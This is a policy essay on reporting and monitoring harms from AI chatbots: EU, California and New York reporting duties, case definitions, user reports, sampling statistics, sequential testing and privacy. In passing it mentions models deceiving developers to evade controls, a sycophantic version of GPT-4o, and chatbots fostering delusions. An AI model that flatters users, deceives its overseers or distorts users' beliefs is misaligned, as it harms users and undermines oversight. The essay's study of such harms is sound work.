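The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 55 is probably more important for harm from chatbots.

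Both articles concern a "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers incidents where an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses.

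Under Article 73, a company must report an incident as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

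California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

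New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version used much higher thresholds, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report.

| | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Applies since August 2026, but perhaps to very few systems |
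| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Applies from 2027 |

The EU's postponement of part of the AI Act in July 2026 complicates the status of Article 73. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, delays the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain products. Articles 55 and 73 are outside the postponed sections. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Article 73 as in force since 2 August for some product-related systems.

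However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. Article 73 may therefore have almost nothing to apply to until the end of 2027.

Companies also lack firm guidance on what to report. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025, but Latham & Watkins reported that the Commission was taking comments on a draft until that November. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition of a serious incident uses vague or undefined terms.

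### What the reports leave out

The European Commission says Article 73 aims to detect risks early. But none of the four duties requires a company to give exposure figures, so a regulator could not calculate a rate from the reports. Outside researchers may not even learn how many reports there are. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU law does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports, and that neither state's law requires public disclosure.

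The requirement for a likely causal link creates another gap in reporting. It works for harms as unusual as the birth defects thalidomide caused. But if a high-risk AI system slightly raised the rate of a common illness, as rofecoxib did, no single case would appear to be caused by the system, so a company could comply with Article 73 without reporting any of the additional cases.

California's definition leaves out most of the harms that people have linked to chatbots. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation would not normally fit any of its categories. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

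### The case for narrow laws, and against them

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that adverse event reporting costs companies little because they pay only when an event happens. This is true of narrow laws, but a broad duty to report could cost far more. If OpenAI had to report every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would file 630,000 reports a week, based on its own estimate that 0.07% of its 900 million weekly users show such signs. If each report took ten minutes to read, a regulator would need about 2,600 full-time staff for the reading alone.

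*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with narrowly defined, severe events because too many reports of minor events can hide the important ones. It cites Sentinel, an FDA programme for monitoring drug safety, which began with narrow criteria and expanded as it matured. American regulators also have little money for this work. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

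A clear duty is also harder to evade. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how carmakers used unclear American rules to avoid handing over documents about defects. In another example, some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

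Short reporting deadlines are also better suited to severe events. A company can find out within days that someone has died, but it might need months to establish that its users have become slightly more gullible.

Critics of narrow laws argue that they miss most of the incidents regulators could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a law that covered only major harm would have missed almost all the incidents. Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend Article 73 to every type of incident, using a common classification, and to support independent databases that could be used to check companies' reports.

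Extending the duty would help with harms that companies notice, but much less with harm spread thinly over many users, which Sidhu and colleagues think companies may be unable to detect. If a company had to report every slightly misled user, the total would mostly reflect how hard it had looked. Gailmard and colleagues propose compulsory reports for severe events and voluntary ones for milder harm. But voluntary reports can't show how common milder harm is either, so measuring it requires a sample.

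### Why one system is not enough

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that every reporting system involves. The table applies these choices to chatbots.

| Choice | Grave incidents | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Holding companies to account | Learning about harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, to a regulator | Users, families and clinics, to an independent body |
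| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights | Mainly safety |
| How far the harm has gone | Actual harm and the most dangerous near misses | Any harm or near miss |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open | Confidential |
| What follows | Investigation and possible penalties | Follow-up, analysis and published findings |

Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to someone who can punish them. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

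Companies may not join even a well-designed voluntary system. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme that NASA runs. AI companies might be just as reluctant, which is a reason to build the voluntary system around users and clinics.

### Defining a case

The people who run the system should define a case in writing before anyone starts counting. They could start from a monitoring question like the one Mengesha and colleagues used for self-harm, and add levels of severity. These levels should describe what happened to the user, which the scale for the Claude conversations does not do.

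For false beliefs, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What happened | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user came to believe something false with the chatbot's support, but did not act on it | Random sample |
| Moderate | The user acted on the belief and lost something important, such as a job or a relationship | Random sample and users' reports |
| Severe | The user had a psychotic episode, went to hospital or died | Users' reports, clinics and companies |

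The definition must also specify what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people. For health harms, the simplest answer is to count each person once per episode. Each record should include the model version and the dates of use.

### Letting users report

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator would look for patterns as the reports accumulate, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the company behind the system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outside body.

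Aggregation distinguishes this kind of system from an ordinary complaints service. Dai and colleagues give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Customers get replies, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints have not led to any wider enforcement. By contrast, US health officials monitor reports of illness after vaccination for side effects that appear unusually often.

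Grouping reports can also show who is at risk. Doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in some people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. Later analysis of the American vaccine reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that analyzing the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner.

Suppose a chatbot normally attracts 100 reports of delusions a month, 10 of them about teenagers. One month there are 130, 40 of them about teenagers. Separating the reports by age shows that those about teenagers have quadrupled and the others have not changed, whereas the 30% rise in the total could be mistaken for a modest problem affecting everybody. The rise in reports about teenagers would be a signal of harm to a susceptible subgroup, unless a news story had just prompted parents to report.

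People tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A report button inside the chatbot would therefore collect more reports than a government website, and the company could automatically attach the model version to each report, though families would need a separate way to report.

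A clinician should follow up each severe case by contacting the person or their family, asking about other possible causes and, with permission, reading the conversations. For milder cases, checking a random selection would be enough, and would also show how many reports were mistaken or malicious. Dai and colleagues warn of campaigns like "review bombing", in which crowds post bad reviews of a product to damage it.

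### Estimating how many cases nobody reported

Users' reports will be incomplete, and the share that is missing may change from year to year. Researchers can sometimes estimate it by comparing two separate lists of cases. If list A contains 20% of all cases and has no connection with list B, it should also contain about 20% of the cases on list B. The estimated total is

**total cases = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists**

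Suppose that users and families report 200 psychotic episodes linked to chatbots, clinics find 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,000 cases. The lists contain 320 different people, so about 680 cases are missing from both. With only 30 people on both lists, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by nearly 300 in either direction.

A connection between the lists can cause much larger errors. If clinics encouraged patients to fill in the public form and the overlap doubled to 60, the estimate would fall to 500, even if the true number were still 1,000.

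The method can also fail when nobody passes names from one list to the other. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients went to hospital, and that they are much more likely than the rest to appear on either list:

| | True cases | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to hospital | 200 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Did not go to hospital | 800 | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 64 |

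The lists are the same length as before, but the estimate is only about 470, less than half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately would give about 200 and 750, and the total would be much closer to the true number. But the estimate of 750 depends on only four people, and one more or fewer would change it by 150 or more. The method is best for finding out whether reports cover most cases or only a small share.

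With more than two sources, analysts can check whether particular pairs overlap unusually often. Wei and Heim describe a main system and at least ten others that record collisions between aircraft and wildlife in American aviation. One study estimated that 91% of collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the regulator. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%.

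### Sampling ordinary conversations

Users' reports and clinics' lists will miss most of the mild harm, because few people report it or see a doctor about it. To measure it, an independent body could draw a random sample of conversations every month and grade them against the case definition. The sampling rule and the grading have to stay the same, or a change in method could look like a change in harm. If a better AI grader becomes available, it should also regrade some old conversations to show how its results differ from the previous grader's.

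The sample should also include a short questionnaire about what users did afterwards, which some could answer a few weeks later if they agreed.

The size of the sample depends mainly on how common the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each period is

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

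Detecting a 20% rise in a mild harm, from 2% of conversations to 2.4%, takes about 21,000 conversations per period. About 2% of Claude conversations had mild potential for distorted actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only 0.077%, and detecting a 20% rise from that rate takes about 560,000 conversations per period, or 27 times as many.

| Starting rate | Example | Needed per period for a 20% rise | Needed per period for a doubling |
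|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Mild potential for distorted actions | 21,000 conversations | 1,100 conversations |
| 0.077% | Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 560,000 conversations | 31,000 conversations |
| 0.014% | Suicide in the United States in one year | 3.1 million people | 170,000 people |

At five minutes per conversation, one person could grade the 21,000 in about a year of full-time work, but the 560,000 would take 27 years. An AI grader would be much faster, but its mistakes would increase the sample needed, especially when the harm is rare. If it found 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations, the sample for the common harm would have to grow from 21,000 to about 36,000. The sample for the rare harm would have to grow from 560,000 to nearly 9 million, because false flags would outnumber real cases by more than ten to one.

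Researchers can therefore use severe reports to discover that a harm exists and milder events to track whether it is getting better or worse. For example, researchers can learn what to look for from a single report of a man who thinks he can protect Europe from tariffs. They would then do better to track mild false beliefs in a sample than to wait for enough similar breakdowns to show a trend. This works only if the mild and severe harms have related causes, so researchers should keep checking the severe cases too.

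The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten conversations from the same person provide less information than one from each of ten people, so the sample should include only one conversation per user. Analysts can then give more weight to conversations from heavy users, who would otherwise count too little.

A general sample can also miss a rise in harm within a subgroup. If 5% of users are teenagers, a sample of 21,000 contains only about 1,050 of them, barely enough to detect a doubling of a harm that starts at 2%. Tracking teenagers as closely as users overall would take a separate sample of 21,000 teenagers.

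### Exposure figures and clinics

A random sample gives a rate, but estimating the total number of people harmed also requires knowing how much people use the chatbot. Companies should report the number of users, conversations and hours each month, separately for each model version, country and age group. They should also report how use is distributed among users, because an average of ten minutes a day could mean that everyone talks to the chatbot for ten minutes, or that one user in 50 talks to it for more than eight hours and the rest hardly use it.

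The EU could collect these figures through Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article does not specify how companies should analyse the data. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish a voluntary template by September 2027. The Commission could include exposure in the template, but companies would not have to use it.

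A fixed group of clinics should ask every new patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbot use, whatever the apparent cause of the illness. This would measure severe harm without relying on a patient or doctor to suspect a chatbot. If the share of patients whose illness seemed connected with a chatbot rose after a burst of news coverage, the coverage would be a less likely explanation than it was for the Danish records, because staff would have been asking everyone all along. Patients might still be quicker to blame a chatbot after reading the coverage, so the questions should be mainly about hours and habits of use.

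Suppose that chatbots contribute to 3% of first psychotic episodes. To detect a doubling of that share, clinics would need about 750 patients in each period, which a network of large clinics could recruit. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 14,000 patients per period, or one in seven of the adolescents and young adults who have a first episode in the United States each year. The clinics could therefore detect large changes and check whether a rise in users' reports reflected a real rise in cases.

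### Deciding in advance when to act

The more often a regulator tests the data, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it tests each week's reports separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, even if nothing has changed. A single test at the end of the year would keep that chance at 5%, but people could be harmed in the meantime.

*Sequential testing* lets analysts look as often as they like by setting a stricter threshold at the start. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American system for monitoring vaccines, that continuous sequential analysis finds signals faster and with greater statistical power. The basic method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two explanations fit all the reports so far. To test whether reports have doubled, an analyst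 calculates

**likelihood ratio = 2^*c* × *e*^(−*E*)**

where *c* is the number of reports so far and *E* is the number expected at the normal rate. A ratio of 20 means that these reports would be 20 times as likely if the rate had doubled as if it had not changed. If the rate has not changed, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, however often the analyst checks.

Suppose that a chatbot normally attracts five reports of severe delusions a month:

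| Month | New reports | Total | Expected total | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 26 | 15 | 20.5 |

The ratio passes 20 in the third month, even though no single month looks dramatic. With only one expected report a month, a true doubling would typically take about eight months to detect. Vaccine researchers often use a version of the test that doesn't require choosing the size of the increase in advance.

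The expected number has to rise with exposure, or ordinary growth will trigger the alarm. Publicity can still trigger it, so crossing the threshold should lead to an investigation in which analysts check whether the random sample and the clinics show the same rise.

The rule should also specify what the company must do if a mild harm becomes more common. After an update, for example, a company could compare 1,100 conversations from the new version with 1,100 from the old one. If the rate of a mild harm had doubled from 2% to 4%, the company would restore the old version while it investigated. Restoring an old version is a much smaller step than withdrawing a drug, since OpenAI took only about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o. If the rate had risen by only a fifth, from 2% to 2.4%, a written explanation and a larger sample might be enough.

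Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for a company to set aside a warning, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a surveillance system that reads their conversations could itself cause harm. Removing names may not be enough, because a report of a suicide that gives the person's age, town and month of death could identify them to anyone who reads the local news.

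*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the amount of detail readers get should depend on whether a report is for publication, for reproducing a failure or for a court. Standard reports would use coded categories instead of written accounts, with each category broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. The paper cites European aviation, where the law requires some incidents to be reported but also requires identifying details to be removed.

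A clinician who follows up a severe case needs the full account, with the person's permission, because coded categories alone are not enough to judge whether a chatbot caused the illness. Outside researchers could work with the codes. For the random sample, an AI model could grade conversations inside the company's own systems, and the company could release only the totals. Reviewers would need to read a small number of conversations to check the grading, and could ask those users for consent first.

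Comparing two lists of cases is difficult because somebody has to know when the same person is on both. A separate organisation could give each person a single code, use it in place of their name on both lists, and then delete the names, so that the analysts would see only the codes.

### Control of the data

A company that runs its own reporting system has the best information about its product, but Dai and colleagues warn that it could define the system's scope too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. Outside bodies are more independent but have less data and often run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

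One remedy is for the company to keep the conversations while an independent body chooses the sample, sets the grading instructions and publishes the results. The company could not then select flattering examples or change the case definition after a month of poor results. Auditors could check the sample against the exposure figures to confirm that it came from all of the company's traffic.

The EU already has some of the powers this would require. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes of July 2026. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can appoint independent experts, order a company to give it access and make the company keep relevant data. If the company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. But the Office can use information from its investigations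 only for the purposes of the AI Act, so these powers might not allow it to share the data with health researchers, and a permanent system would probably need its own law.

### False alarms

A threshold of 20 limits false alarms for one harm in one group. If analysts track 20 harms in four age groups, they are running 80 tests and could expect up to four false alarms even if nothing has changed. Raising the threshold to 1,600 would keep the chance of any false alarm across all 80 tests below 5%.

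That protection delays detection. With five expected reports a month, a true doubling would typically take nearly four months to reach the higher threshold and less than two to reach the lower one. A sensible compromise would be to use the lower threshold to decide when clinicians should read the reports, which takes little effort, and the higher one to decide when to warn the public based on reports alone.
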